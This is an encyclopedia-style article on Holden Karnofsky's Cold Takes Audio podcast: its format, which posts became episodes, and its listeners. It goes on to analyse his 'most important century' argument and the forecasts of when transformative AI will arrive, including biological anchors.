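# Cold Takes Audio: Holden Karnofsky's Readings of His Blog

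## The podcast: its format, narrator, contents and listeners

Cold Takes Audio is a podcast on which Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist and writer on the risks of AI, read aloud the longer posts from his blog, Cold Takes. It ran for 50 episodes, about seventeen and a half hours in all, between July 2021 and February 2023. Half of the episodes are about AI and AI forecasting. They include a series arguing that advanced AI could make this century the most important ever for humanity, and a later run on how AI might go wrong and what people could do about it. The other half cover a range of subjects, including prehistoric violence, Beethoven and the oddities of nonprofit boards.

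### Karnofsky and his blog

Karnofsky came to blogging from philanthropy. According to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*, he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007 and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2014, and he led the latter as CEO and then co-CEO until 2023. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. A Harvard profile, the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, ranks it among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. So for nearly all of the podcast's run, he was helping decide where a good deal of the field's money went. Fortune (2025) describes him as closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find ways to do the most good.

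Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025, according to Fortune. The Berkman Klein Center says he works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments for reducing the risks of the company's AI systems. Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)* still lists him as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank he has since left. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and one of its founders. They married in 2017, before he recorded any of the readings. The marriage is relevant to the last reading, which is about what AI companies should do.

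He launched the blog on 13 July 2021. In *New blog*, Karnofsky (2021) told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he was writing for people "interested in EA-ish topics, but don't necessarily have any background in them". He seems to have meant it, since he later asked in *Seeking beta readers* for volunteers to read drafts, having found that people who knew little about a subject were the ones who noticed what was off in how he presented it. The blog's name comes from his habit of holding posts back for at least a month after writing them.

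In Cold Takes' *First Post* (2021), Karnofsky listed the series he had in mind. In one, he would make the case about the most important century. In others, he would ask whether life has improved over history, whether the world has become worse at innovation, how to decide what to believe, and how far utilitarian ethics can go. Most of the podcast follows that list fairly closely.

Two terms from the AI posts need defining. *Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to bring the world into a new, qualitatively unfamiliar future. Karnofsky uses "transformative" this way in the series' roadmap, Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series*. *Misaligned AI* is AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* uses a narrower and grimmer definition: advanced AI with objectives of its own "which aren't compatible with human existence".

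### The format and the narrator

Karnofsky describes the show on Apple Podcasts as "Amateur read-throughs of blog posts", for people who prefer listening to reading. It is listed there under the creator name Cold Takes. Each of the 50 episode titles corresponds to something on the blog, and there are no interviews.

Karnofsky narrated the "Most Important Century" series himself. He probably narrated the later episodes too, though the evidence is less direct: Karnofsky (2021), in *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces*, wrote of "audio" as something he personally did or did not provide for a given post. The only real doubt is about who read a guest post by Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting work the series summarizes. The episode's title credits her as the author, and its description doesn't name a reader.

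Reading these posts aloud can't have been straightforward, since many depend on things a listener can't see. "All Possible Views" makes much of its case with a timeline chart of the galaxy, on which all of human history is too thin to show. It also has nine footnotes, one of which contains the definition of misaligned AI just quoted. "Summary of history", which also became an episode, presents the human past in a single large table.

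Karnofsky probably skipped part of the text, most likely footnotes, in four of the recordings. The Cold Takes front page gives an estimated reading time for each post. People normally read silently faster than they speak, so a full recording should last longer than the estimate. Most do, but these four do not. For example, "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe" has an estimate of 36 minutes and a recording of just under 29, while "Jobs that can help with the most important century" has the same estimate and a recording of under 31. A brisk delivery could explain some of the gap.

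He also seems to have changed hosting companies early on. An older feed on Podbean, Cold Takes (2021), stops on 15 September 2021, after 13 episodes. Cotra's guest post followed five days later on the current feed, which has all 50 episodes and is hosted by Buzzsprout, according to My Podcast Data's *Cold Takes Audio*. The Podbean page lacks every episode devoted to misaligned AI, though it looks complete.

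A separate feed, CT-Consolidated, is for people who would rather listen to a whole series at once. Karnofsky said in *CT-Consolidated* that each episode would combine several posts on a theme. Only one such episode exists, *The "most important century" series (consolidated)*. The same posts are also available as a PDF, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, and in a Kindle version.

### Which posts became episodes

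Karnofsky recorded about half of the blog. The front page lists 103 posts, and the podcast's 50 episodes cover 50 of them, though not one to one. He split "Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal" into two episodes, and he appears to have combined two short posts, on stakeholder management and on cost disease, in one episode.

Karnofsky's stated rule was that shorter pieces got no audio, and he mostly followed it. By the front page's estimates, 43 of the 44 posts that take 12 minutes or more to read have an episode, compared with seven of the 59 shorter posts.

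His publishing schedule helps explain the exceptions. At the launch he promised one long piece and a couple of shorter ones each week, and the long piece came out on Tuesdays. On all 24 Tuesdays from 13 July to 21 December 2021, the blog published a post that also became an episode. So he generally recorded the week's main piece, whatever its length. "Has Life Gotten Better?" takes only nine minutes to read, but it was the Tuesday post and it opened a series.

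"Call to Vigilance" has an episode but doesn't fit even this version of the rule, because it is a five-minute post published on a Wednesday. It closes the "Most Important Century" series, though, and the audio series would have been odd without its ending. Only one post of 12 minutes or more has no episode. It is a 13-minute post arguing that "biological anchors", Cotra's method of forecasting transformative AI from estimates of the computation it would need, is for bounding the date, not pinpointing it. Karnofsky published it as a supplement on a Thursday, two months after the series ended.

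The series roadmap lists six such supplements, and he recorded none of them. Two have titles that begin "Weak point in 'most important century'". In these he concedes that he should have said more about how complete automation has to be for his conclusions to follow, and about how AI could lead to lock-in, a state in which a civilization's basic features become fixed for a very long time. People who only listened to the podcast did not hear his own account of where the argument was weak. There is no reason to suspect that he left these posts out to hide the weaknesses, since he did not record side pieces.

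The rule also explains how the podcast ended. The last episode, "What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century", came out on 20 February 2023. The blog has had three posts since then, on what governments can do, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and, in January 2024, job openings. Each takes six minutes or less to read, too short to have been recorded even when the podcast was active. Karnofsky stopped writing long posts but never formally closed the podcast. In the 2024 post, excerpted in ooh.directory's *Cold Takes*, he wrote that he was no longer prioritizing the blog.

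### What the episodes contain

My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Cold Takes Audio* has the date and length of each one. Added up by subject, they come out like this:

| Subject | Episodes | Total length | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most Important Century" series | 14 | 4 h 22 min | July to September 2021 |
| Later readings on AI risk | 10 | 4 h 21 min | June 2022 to February 2023 |
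| Track record of past futurists | 1 | 21 min | June 2022 |
| Other subjects | 25 | 8 h 31 min | September 2021 to June 2022 |
| All episodes | 50 | 17 h 35 min | July 2021 to February 2023 |

The episodes came out in the order of the argument, with one exception. In the roadmap, Cotra's guest post on why advanced AI could turn out misaligned comes in the middle of the series, before the forecasts. On the podcast it came out last, after "Call to Vigilance", so people who listened week by week heard the conclusion before the guest post.

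Eight of the 25 episodes on other subjects, the largest group, are about whether life has gotten better. Most writing on that question covers the last few centuries, but Karnofsky wanted to cover all of human history. He is confident that life has improved since the Industrial Revolution but found the earlier trend much less clear, as he explains in "Did life get better during the pre-industrial era? (Ehhhh)". In "Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad", he examines the claim that hunter-gatherers had strong gender equality and concludes that, as far as he could tell, they did not.

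Three episodes concern innovation. "Where's Today's Beethoven?", at 37 minutes the longest reading outside the AI group, begins with the puzzle of why the most acclaimed figures in art and science come disproportionately from long ago, when there are far more people, and far more educated people, today. One of its follow-ups argues that anyone who wants more innovation should think about population rather than about recapturing the culture of a golden age.

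Two more are about utopia. In "Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly", Karnofsky examines why imagined perfect societies tend to be so unappealing. A week later, in "Visualizing Utopia", he tries to describe one that avoids the usual pitfalls.

Four episodes are about ethics and how to do good. "Future-Proof Ethics" observes that ethics based on common sense has a horrible historical track record, and asks whether a person today could do better. "Defending One-Dimensional Ethics" is the first of Karnofsky's dialogues on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most for everyone's combined well-being. In a later episode he debates himself on whether preventing extinction is good because it saves the eight billion people alive or because it allows vastly more people to live afterwards. "Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny" describes five conflicting views of how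 to help the world.

Five episodes are about methods of inquiry. "Minimal-trust investigations", probably the most personal, describes the activity that Karnofsky credits with forming the way he thinks. He picks a claim he would ordinarily accept on other people's word, suspends that trust, and investigates the claim fully himself, partly to learn whom to trust next time. Other episodes in this group cover learning by writing, Bayesian reasoning (in his version, writing down probabilities and values before deciding), and what it is like to work for months on a question with no clear specification.

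The last three are about institutions. "Nonprofit Boards are Weird" has the description "With great power comes, er, unclear responsibility and zero accountability". Karnofsky knew the subject firsthand because he once sat on OpenAI's board. Of the other two, one covers ideal systems of governance and the other covers stakeholder management and cost disease.

The podcast covered a variety of topics until it took a five-month break in 2022. It returned on 29 November with "Why Would AI 'Aim' To Defeat Humanity?", and all nine episodes from then to the end are about AI.

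### Who listened

Many people have read Karnofsky's essays or heard him discuss them, and this audience is easily mistaken for the podcast's. It is much harder to say how many have heard him read the essays aloud.

Karnofsky does not appear to have published download figures. In March 2022 he asked readers, in *Cold Takes reader survey*, to fill out a ten-minute form that included basic questions about themselves, but he does not seem to have published the answers either.

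The remaining evidence about the podcast's listeners is limited. My Podcast Data lists the show in Apple's social sciences charts on a few days in 2026, more than three years after the last episode. In Britain, it ranked 45th on 20 April and 96th two days later. In June it reappeared at 49th and fell to 100th within three days. In Canada, it fell from 61st to 96th over three days in April. These rankings are relative to other shows in one category and one country, so they can't be converted into listener numbers. The brief appearances and quick declines look more like small bursts of new interest than a large regular audience, but they are evidence that people are still discovering the podcast.

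A few individual listeners also left comments. When Karnofsky announced the blog on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luke Freeman thanked him for recording the audio. Peter Slattery first suggested that Karnofsky make videos, then wrote twelve days later that he had listened and subscribed, and that he looked forward to hearing the show while walking or working. One Apple Podcasts review reads, in full, "Really enjoy these podcasts!" These comments confirm that the recordings did what Karnofsky made them for, though they come from people who were pleased enough to write, and the Forum commenters already belonged to the community he hoped to reach beyond.

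The places where Karnofsky advertised the audio also don't show how many people listened to it. Karnofsky (2021) put a link to it at the top of the Forum copy of "All Possible Views", which has a score of +222 from readers' votes. The copy on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, includes instructions to search for Cold Takes Audio, as does the Forum's page for the whole series, *The Most Important Century*. Thousands of people may have seen those links, but the vote score measures how Forum readers received the essay, whether or not anyone listened to the audio.

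Evidence for the essays' wider audience is much better. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, the journalist Ezra Klein told his audience that on some level he had "a lot of trouble believing" the wilder predictions but thought them worth entertaining. Klein had also tweeted about the "Rowing, Steering" post. Karnofsky replied to him on the blog in *Cold Links*, where he also answered Will Buckner, a critic of the post on gender relations. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced Cold Takes as "one of the most interesting blogs on the internet" in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a conversation of nearly two hours. All of this attention went to the writing rather than the audio readings, though listeners to either interview heard Karnofsky make some of the same arguments.

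Even complete download figures from Buzzsprout would not fully measure the audience for the recorded posts, because audio versions have also circulated elsewhere. TYPE III AUDIO, a narration service, offers a feed of "Narrations of posts from Cold Takes and the EA Forum". The feed lists no narrator, so it could contain Karnofsky's own recordings, readings by someone else, or a mixture.

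## The argument of the "Most Important Century" readings: digital people and PASTA

Karnofsky spreads his case for the "most important century" over several readings and never numbers its premises. The roadmap on Cold Takes comes closest to a single statement of it. Reduced to its main steps, the argument runs:

1. A stable, galaxy-wide civilization is possible eventually.
2. Technology that copies or automates human minds could bring it on quickly.
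3. Such technology is likely to arrive this century.
4. So people now alive may be able to shape a very long future.

Later readings give the forecasts behind premise 3. The case for the other premises is in the first few readings and some of the unrecorded supplements.

### The galaxy argument

"All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild" defends premise 1, mostly by arguing that the alternatives are wild too. Karnofsky starts by observing that spreading through the galaxy looks feasible and that nobody seems to have done it yet. At the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, filling the Milky Way would take about 1.4 billion years, a figure he considers a massive overestimate. If it happens at all, people alive today are among the first of an enormous number of people.

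In what Karnofsky calls the "conservative" view, he is far too optimistic about AI, and expansion has to wait 500 years, or even 100,000 years while civilizations rise and fall. He points out that the delay wouldn't fill one pixel on his timeline of the galaxy, so the present would still come just before the biggest change in the galaxy's history.

A skeptic can escape that conclusion only by holding that expansion will never happen, perhaps because settling other planets is impossible, nobody will want to, or humanity will die out first. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, which is a larger concession than his title suggests, but he denies that anyone can be confident that humanity won't spread across the galaxy. He says signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind, since whatever had stopped those species from spreading would probably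 stop humans too.

That is enough for premise 1, which claims only possibility, but it doesn't single out this century. A long critique on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that Karnofsky treats arrival in 100 years and arrival in 100,000 as much the same, even though the longer period contains a thousand centuries and his title refers to one. The objection is fair to this reading taken alone, since the case for this century in particular depends on premises 2 and 3.

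### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, mainly to explore economic growth. One person walks in and two identical people walk out, with the same skills and memories. Copies cost something to make, but their number is unlimited. In one playful example, copies of Beyoncé could each specialize in a different genre.

In standard economic models, output depends on labor, capital and productivity. People supply the labor and also have the ideas that raise productivity. If extra output allows people to have more children, the larger population has more ideas, which raise output again. In Karnofsky's example, two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles production, so output rises to eight units and the population soon grows to eight. Each of the eight then has a weaker idea that multiplies production by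 only 1.5, but output still reaches 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units.

Growth of this kind keeps accelerating. Karnofsky thinks this pattern roughly fits the last 5,000 years up to the demographic transition, when people began having fewer children as they got richer. Since then, extra output has mostly made people richer rather than more numerous, and growth has been steady. With the Duplicator, extra output could again produce more people, who would be adults from the start. He suggests the economy, which now doubles every few decades, could then double every year or even every month.

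Karnofsky acknowledges that economists dispute the historical fit. A more serious problem is that ideas get harder to find. His example allows for this only once, when the effect of a new idea drops from doubling production to multiplying it by 1.5. If the eight later ideas had each raised production by 1%, output would have gone from eight units to fewer than nine, and growth would not have exploded. The number of thinkers has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Karnofsky states this condition in a footnote, though the whole result depends on it.

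### Digital people

Karnofsky devoted three episodes to digital people, his example of a technology that could do the same job as the Duplicator, which nobody is going to build. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he asks his audience to imagine a computer simulation of a specific person, living in a virtual environment and reacting to everything in it as that person would. He usually has in mind people created by mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it. The term "digital people" also covers conscious digital descendants of humanity who are quite unlike anyone alive now.

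The middle episode, *Digital People FAQ*, answers basic questions about digital people. It introduces the idea with a 1990s video game that crudely simulates the football player Jerry Rice. If designers kept improving the simulation until the virtual Rice joked with his virtual children and filed his virtual taxes exactly as the real one would, they would have made a digital person.

Karnofsky thinks a digital copy of him would be conscious, and offers two thought experiments. In the first, someone replaces his neurons one at a time with electronic devices that send exactly the same signals, until his brain is entirely digital. Because the signals are the same, his behavior can't change. He therefore wouldn't notice his experience fading, since if he did he could say so, and that would be a change in behavior. In the second, he talks to a digital copy of himself. The copy insists that it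 is conscious, for the same reasons he would give, and he sees no rational basis for contradicting it.

A skeptic can grant nearly all of this, because the setup guarantees that the copy will claim to be conscious whether or not it has any experiences. Karnofsky answers that a person's own observations of being conscious come from patterns of information processing, which a computer could share. That is a respectable position in the philosophy of mind, but it is the point in dispute. Against it, Long (2022), in *Digital people*, cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that the brain's chemical and biological details are essential to how it functions. If so, even the first replacement would change something.

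Long also questions whether the future would contain many digital people, since advanced AI might do the same work more efficiently than a detailed simulation of a brain. This matters less to the series as a whole than it might seem, because Karnofsky says that simulations without consciousness would still be enormously productive and could settle the galaxy. The moral stakes would be lower, because the simulations' lives wouldn't matter in themselves, but the simulations would still determine what life was like for biological humans.

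Karnofsky guesses that computing power isn't the main obstacle to digital people. When he wrote, a $10,000 computer could do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, within a factor of ten of the best guess he cites for matching a brain's inputs and outputs. A computer that met the high-end estimate of 10²² would have cost around a trillion dollars. The hard part is neuroscience, which he concedes doesn't seem anywhere near ready. He expects digital people within decades only if something else, mainly AI, speeds up research first. Digital people illustrate where premise 2 might lead, but they can't do much to support it.

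Digital people could run thousands or millions of times faster than humans. They could make temporary copies to finish a job, then let the copies retire to a pleasant virtual life, run slowly to keep costs down. Someone who wondered whether meditation helps could have a copy try it for several years, then compare themselves with the copy. Their world need not have disease, hunger or violence. But whoever controlled the computer could also control everything its inhabitants experienced. If the law let server owners run whatever they liked, people could copy others and experiment on the copies or force them to work. Karnofsky thinks such a world could be very good or very bad, and that how it began could determine which.

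### The limits to growth

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues from arithmetic instead. Growth of 2% a year feels normal because it has lasted for generations. At that rate, the economy doubles about every 35 years, and over 8,200 years it would multiply by 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰.

For comparison, he takes a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 × 10¹² times that of the Sun, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. Both choices raise the number of atoms, which is still only about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹. Each atom would have to support roughly six economies the size of today's world economy. Even at the speed of light, travelers couldn't leave the galaxy in time to find more atoms.

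The obvious reply is that growth doesn't have to use more matter, since people can come to value the same atoms more. Karnofsky considers an extreme version of this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth a year of the world's output, that every second of a year is that good, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having such a year. Growth of 2% a year would pass even that total in 9,150 years. He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but because growth is exponential, correcting the error brings the date forward by only a little over a century.

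So growth at today's rate will almost certainly end. The calculation doesn't show when, and it is consistent with another 80 centuries of growth at that rate. *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* responds to people who asked why they should care yet. Karnofsky tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the current rate of growth has only just begun. That explains why he finds the present strange, but it is no reason to expect growth to depart from that rate this century.

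Karnofsky has another reason, a curve that David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted to past growth. If extended, the curve reaches infinity this century, which Karnofsky takes to mean that growth would be as fast as possible until the economy hits physical limits. But he also says that growth stopped accelerating a couple of hundred years ago, when extra output stopped producing extra people. Growth could return to the curve only if something else took the place of those extra people.

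### PASTA and its feedback loop

Karnofsky's candidate is PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI that could take over essentially all the work people now do to speed up advances in science and technology. It can be one system or many working together. He imagines some AIs writing papers, some designing experiments or judging the results, and others managing the rest.

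PASTA is defined by the work it does, which distinguishes it from several similar ideas. Digital people are assumed to be conscious, whereas PASTA might have no experiences and nothing like a human personality. Human-level AI would match people at everything, but PASTA is a narrower target, since a system could be bad at looking after toddlers and still qualify. AI that replaces drivers or call-center staff could upend the labor market without being PASTA, because people would still have to come up with the new ideas.

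That last difference determines whether the feedback loop closes. Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* describes three cases. For most of history, more resources meant more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. Today, more resources make people richer but leave the pace of new ideas about the same. With PASTA, more resources would mean more AIs, which would come up with more ideas, including better and cheaper ways to make PASTA. Karnofsky argues that AI that only assists researchers doesn't have this effect, because the slowly growing supply of researchers still limits the pace.

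Economists have since modeled versions of this loop formally. In *GATE* (2025), for example, economic growth funds AI investment and the resulting automation feeds back into growth, with added costs for expanding computing power quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds two conditions for automated AI research to keep accelerating. AI has to become more capable, so that fewer tasks need a human, and more efficient, so that the same computers can run more automated researchers. Without efficiency gains, the number of researchers is fixed, which is the problem Karnofsky identified with humans. If doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, each round of improvement more than supplies the research effort needed for the next.

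### If automation is incomplete

In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, Karnofsky says the weakest point in the series is the possibility that AI could do only 99% of the work. AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory approval. The last 1% could then hold up everything else. Even with full automation, progress might have to wait for slow experiments in the real world.

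Jones and Tonetti give the worry a precise form. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so that a great deal of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, which they set below one. If it is one-half, total output Y follows a simple rule:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

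If 100 tasks each produce one unit, Y is 1/100. If machines then produce infinite amounts of 99 of them, Y rises only to 1, a hundredfold gain, because the remaining task still produces one unit.

That weakens Karnofsky's argument less than it first appears. A world with a hundred times today's scientific output would still be unfamiliar enough to fit his argument, and everyone freed from the other 99 tasks could work on the last one. The harder question is how long it would take to automate those 99 tasks.

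Jones and Tonetti's answer depends heavily on which historical trend they extend. If AI continues the broad pattern of US automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. They call even that explosion "notably slow", but it would be fast enough for Karnofsky's argument, which only requires it to happen this century. Neither date deserves much weight, because the paper is preliminary and they used ChatGPT to measure which tasks firms had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic".

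Other economists are also divided. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that growth will speed up only once the vast majority of weak links are gone, since people must still decide which hypotheses to test. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which surveys this research, describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the forecasts of economists and AI optimists differ so much largely because economists take these bottlenecks seriously.

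Karnofsky replies that AI might not need to automate the whole economy, or even the whole of science. It might be enough for AI to develop better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, which could supply the energy, materials and computing power to make more of themselves. This is a good answer to the objection that hairdressing or the work of courts would be hard to automate. It doesn't help if the bottleneck is within this smaller set of industries, such as a chip factory that takes years to build. He admits that he hasn't shown how AI would avoid every bottleneck, and says that his confidence comes partly from talking to informed people and judging who made sense. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for something close to full automation, but much weaker for anything short of it.

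### Lock-in and the step to a long future

A dramatic transition this century could still leave few traces in a million years. Karnofsky's argument that its effects could last for billions of years relies on lock-in. Societies change because rulers die, generations replace one another, governments lose track of what their subjects are doing, and climates shift. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky argues that advanced technology could remove each of these causes. Digital people need not age, and their rulers could program a virtual society to reset itself whenever anyone threatened to take power.

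Karnofsky calls his original treatment of this "pretty hand-wavy". The blog Overcoming Bias had objected that competition between societies would keep forcing change, and he accepts that technology wouldn't obviously end that competition. It might if the first developer of PASTA gained the equivalent of a several-century lead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, though all three are guesses about the politics and warfare of hypothetical societies.

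He also has a cleverer argument, that a society can lock itself in at any time but may never get out afterwards, so lock-in tends to happen eventually. This weakens his next point, that the century could be decisive even if it ended in freedom and continual change, because it would have established that freedom. If free societies keep drifting towards lock-in, the decisive century could still come later. His point would need people to lock in the freedom itself, and he does mention measures to preserve it.

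Even if lock-in doesn't happen, Karnofsky argues, this century would still be humans' last chance to shape the handover to whatever comes after them. Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* separates this weaker claim from the stronger one. In the weaker sense, the century is the most important for humanity, because humans as we know them stop being the main force in events. In the stronger sense, it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because values become fixed for billions of years. If PASTA arrives this century, he gives the weaker claim at least a 50% chance and the stronger at least 25%.

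The Forum critic rightly objects that neither sense includes a way to compare centuries, and Karnofsky's own examples make the problem worse. He imagines a digital person in 2080 announcing the most important decade, more advanced successors announcing the most important day, and all of them being right. He also says he chose the phrase mainly as a wake-up call, and that the series would be "importantly right" even if the title were wrong. The critic sees this as a way to avoid ever defending the title, and it's hard to disagree. The weaker sense does at least describe an event that clearly could happen or not.

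According to the same critique, a long story becomes more convincing with each added detail, even though every extra step that has to hold makes it less probable. If five steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them hold is about one in three. Karnofsky allows for this in his estimates. He gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance by 2100. If the same goes for PASTA, multiplying by his 50% and 25% gives the weaker sense at least a one-in-three chance and the stronger at least one in six. But he doesn't derive the 50% and the 25%, which cover the most disputed steps. The weaker sense is easier to defend because it requires neither lock-in nor a civilization that fills the galaxy, though it does require AI to automate nearly all of research.

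## The readings on when transformative AI will arrive

Premise 3, that the technology will probably arrive this century, depends on a forecast Karnofsky made in 2021. He gave transformative AI, by which he mainly meant PASTA, more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He explains the forecast in four readings released between 17 August and 7 September 2021.

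These numbers are Karnofsky's overall judgment after reading several technical reports, most of them from Open Philanthropy, which he then helped run. In *AI Timelines*, he lists his main sources, including a 2017 survey of AI researchers, Cotra's report on biological anchors, and "Semi-informative Priors", which by design leaves out nearly everything specific to AI.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
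|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

### How much evidence the claim needs

Many people at first find the forecast too wild to believe, and Karnofsky says he did too. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, he expresses that reaction as starting probabilities and asks how far other evidence would have to move them.

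The starting point least favorable to Karnofsky's view is that only one of a great many centuries can be the most important. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries to choose from. Karnofsky replies that if a galaxy-wide civilization begins sometime in the next 100,000 years, there is about a 1-in-1,000 chance that it begins in any given century. He concedes that this is still about a hundred times lower than the 15–30% chance he gives this century.

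"Semi-informative Priors" starts from an old problem in probability, which is to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is how often it has risen before. In the simplest version, if people have tried something for N years without success, the chance that they succeed in the next n years is n/(N + n + 1). AI research was about 65 years old in 2021, so the chance of success within 15 years would be 15/81, or 19%. After 10,000 years of failure, it would be about 0.15%. The report's more careful version gives 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

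From there, reaching Karnofsky's figure for 2036 takes very little extra evidence, but reaching his figure for 2100 takes much more, because going from 20% to two-thirds multiplies the odds by eight.

He also responds to the complaint that enthusiasts have always said AI was just around the corner. According to the history he relies on, hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts expected it in the medium term after that. The boom of the early 1980s was more about commercial software for narrow jobs. So there was one big wave of failed predictions rather than an unbroken series.

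### Why impressive results make a poor trend line

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky says he doesn't expect AI to pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-level research. Computers were better than any human at chess by 1997, yet in 2013 programmers were still competing to write software that could tell dogs from cats. If AI instead matched the brains of insects, then mice, then monkeys, it might show little scientific ability until very near the end of that progression. Karnofsky's friends in AI research also disagreed about the latest results; one would call a new system huge and another would call it minor.

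He therefore looks for an underlying factor that can be measured. Water heated from 70°F to 150°F shows no bubbles, but anyone who knows that it boils at 212°F can tell that it is getting closer to boiling.

Karnofsky was a little too pessimistic about measuring AI capabilities directly. He mentions that AI might learn to do whatever takes a person one second, then ten seconds, but suspects that this would be confusing to follow. The evaluation group METR now tracks something very similar, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), that length was approaching a full day by early 2026. The measure doesn't translate perfectly into real work, but it provides a usable trend line of a kind Karnofsky didn't have.

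In the best survey Karnofsky found, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was about 2061. But others, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave a median of about 2138. The median for automating AI research was about 2104, although AI research is one of the tasks covered by the first question. Karnofsky concludes that the researchers weren't thinking very hard. That seems right, and it means that their agreement with his own forecast is weak evidence for it.

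### Biological anchors, step by step

Cotra's method influenced Karnofsky most. In *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell*, he summarizes her question as roughly when someone will be able to afford to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do. Training means letting a model improve by trial and error, and it takes more computation if the model is bigger or each attempt is longer.

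Cotra starts with the brain, which she estimates performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, raises this tenfold for an AI model, mostly as an allowance for less efficient design. She then estimates the computation needed for training:

training computation = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person would process in one second. H, the horizon, is the number of subjective seconds before it is clear whether an attempt went well. D is the number of attempts, which grows with the number of adjustable values in the model. H is her biggest source of uncertainty. Writing the next word of a sentence takes about a second, while learning to do original research might require attempts that last years. Depending on H, her central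 estimates range from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ operations.

These brain-sized models, with short, medium and long horizons, are three of her six anchors. Another anchor uses the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10²⁸ operations after adjustment. A fifth uses the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The last bases the model's size on the amount of information in the human genome. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra gives the three brain-sized anchors a combined weight of 65%. She reserves 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

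The rest of the method forecasts when companies will be able to afford the computation they need. It accounts for cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms, and increased spending on the largest training runs.

In a simplified example for the medium horizon, F is 10¹⁶ and H is 30,000 subjective seconds, or a little over eight hours. Cotra's central estimate for this anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ operations, which implies about 10¹⁴ attempts. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists her other inputs. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, when a dollar buys 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations (a figure Cotra revised in 2022). Spending then doubles every two years, and the price of computation halves every two and a half. Starting in 2020, better algorithms halve the computation required every two years.

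| | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $5.7 billion | $32 billion | $181 billion |
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations affordable | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 8.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10³⁰ | 4.4 × 10³¹ |
| Operations required | 5.3 × 10³³ | 9.4 × 10³² | 1.7 × 10³² | 2.9 × 10³¹ |

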